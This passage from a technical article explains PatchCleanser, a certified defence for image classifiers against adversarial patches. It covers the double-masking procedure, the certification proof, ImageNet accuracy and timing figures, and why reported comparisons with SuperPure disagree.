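The second round tests whether the first mask removed the patch or only changed its effect. Adding another mask should not change the prediction if the patch is gone, but if the patch is still there, one of the added masks will cover it and probably change the prediction.

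In this invented example, an image is a strip of six segments. The patch can cover any two neighbouring segments, so five masks are enough to cover every possible position: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6. The image shows a dog, but the attacker has placed a patch on segments 5 and 6 to make the classifier label it "cat".

| First mask | Prediction | Predictions after adding each mask in turn | Result |
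|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | cat | not needed | most common label |
| 2–3 | cat | not needed | most common label |
| 3–4 | cat | not needed | most common label |
| 4–5 | fox | fox, fox, fox, fox, dog | rejected |
| 5–6 | dog | dog, dog, dog, dog, dog | returned |

Mask 4–5 covers half of the patch, and the classifier happens to predict "fox" with the other half visible. Adding mask 5–6 covers the whole patch and changes the prediction to "dog", so the defence rejects "fox". Mask 5–6 covers the whole patch by itself, and adding a second mask never changes its prediction of "dog". The defence therefore returns "dog", although three of the five first-round predictions were "cat".

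### What certifies a prediction

For some images, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no patch of the chosen size will cause an error. The condition is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks:

F(m₀ · m₁ · x) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁

Here F is the classifier, x is the clean image and y is its correct label. The two masks may be the same, so the condition also covers single masks. The strip would need 15 such checks.

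The proof considers each way in which the defence could return a wrong label:

- All the first-round predictions could agree on the wrong label. This cannot happen, because one mask covers the patch and therefore gives the correct label.
- A wrong dissenting label could pass the second round. This cannot happen either, because one of the added masks covers the patch and gives the correct label, which breaks the agreement.
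- The defence could fall back on a most common label that is wrong. But then the mask that covers the patch would be a dissenting one, and every added mask would confirm its correct label, so the defence would have returned that label already.

None of these steps depends on what the patch looks like, so the proof also covers an attacker who knows the entire defence. Even if an image fails the condition, the defence may still classify it correctly under any actual attack.

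The check needs the true label, so researchers can run it on a test set but not on a new photograph. A certified accuracy of 62% therefore describes the test set and does not certify any particular new picture.

### Accuracy and cost

A bigger set of masks allows each mask to be smaller. If an image is n pixels wide, the patch is p pixels wide and the defender allows k mask positions in each direction, the distance s between positions and the width m of each mask are

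s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

The half-brackets mean rounding up. Xiang and colleagues normally use six positions in each direction, or 36 masks. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image (about 2% of the area), s is 33 and m is 64. Each mask therefore hides four times the area of the patch, and a pair can hide 16% of the image. Certifying a photograph requires the classifier to label it correctly under all 666 different pairs.

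The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results on ImageNet for a 2% patch, as percentages.

| Defence and classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B/16 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| PatchCleanser, ResMLP | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 |

PatchCleanser lowers ViT's clean accuracy by less than one point from 84.8%. PatchGuard needs a special network in which each local feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can then affect only a few features, and PatchGuard masks those with suspiciously large values. But a small part of the image also carries less information about the object, which explains much of PatchGuard's low clean accuracy. In May 2025, *PatchDEMUX* still described PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for classifiers that give each image one label.

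Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows. For ViT, it is 46.1% with a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% with a 112 × 112 patch. It also tends to be lower for small objects, which a pair of masks can hide completely. To make the classifiers less sensitive to masks, Xiang and colleagues trained them on images with random squares blanked out. Without this training, certified accuracy drops from 62.1% to 59.4% for ViT and from 53.0% to 41.6% for ResNet-50.

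ScaleCert has a certified score of 55.4% for a 2% patch, but its guarantee is weaker than PatchCleanser's. PatchCleanser always returns a label, while ScaleCert guarantees only a correct label or an alarm, so an attacker could make ScaleCert useless by setting off the alarm every time.

### The conflict with SuperPure's measurements

In a non-adaptive test with a 32 × 32 patch, Khalili and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy on ViT for PatchCleanser, compared with 73.7% for SuperPure and 77.8% for SuperPure+. Yet Xiang and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's accuracy is at least 62.1% against a patch of that size.

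An actual attack cannot push accuracy below the certified figure if the classifier, images and masks are the same, so the two groups must have used different set-ups. Khalili and colleagues' ViT scores only 74.8% without a defence or an attack, ten points below Xiang and colleagues', and they probably used it without the extra training on blanked squares. Scaling down the 59.4% certified without that training in proportion to the weaker classifier gives about 52%, so these two differences don't explain the whole gap. Masks designed for a smaller patch could explain the rest, although Khalili and colleagues say they tried several sizes and reported the best results.

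Other measurements of PatchCleanser's accuracy are higher. When Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs with a non-adaptive patch for 100 rounds, PatchCleanser had 77.2% accuracy on ViT, about the same as SuperPure+ in Khalili and colleagues' test. With 200 rounds and ten positions to choose from, the attack reduced this to 69.9%, still above the 63.6% certified for those photographs. Xu and colleagues measured 64.3% on ResNet-50. SuperPure's lead of about 30 points is therefore probably due more to the set-up than to the defences.

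The running times also need correcting. Khalili and colleagues report 36.63 seconds per image for PatchCleanser with 49 masks and 3.89 seconds with 16, compared with 0.58 for SuperPure+. Dividing the PatchCleanser times by the number of ordered mask pairs, 49² and 16², gives 15.3 and 15.2 milliseconds per pair. This close match suggests that they timed PatchCleanser evaluating every ordered pair, which it needs to do only in the worst case.

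On most clean images, PatchCleanser can stop after the first round. With 49 masks at 15 milliseconds each, that round would take about 0.75 seconds, not much longer than SuperPure+. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds with 36 masks on an older graphics card. An attacked image takes longer because the classifier's predictions differ between masks, which triggers the second round.

### Where the guarantee ends

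PatchCleanser's guarantee holds only if the mask set covers the patch, so the defender has to assume a maximum size and a shape. Overestimating the size barely affects clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy gradually. Allowing for more shapes lowers certified accuracy more. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, it was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area.

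Xiang and colleagues also extend PatchCleanser to two patches by replacing single masks with every combination of two masks. Certification then requires correct predictions with up to four masks on the image. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two squares of 1% each and 63.2% for one square of 2%. The number of combinations grows quickly with each additional patch.

PatchCleanser's guarantee therefore does not cover patches scattered over many places. Khalili and colleagues report that PatchCleanser has 0% accuracy against DorPatch, compared with 59% for SuperPure+.
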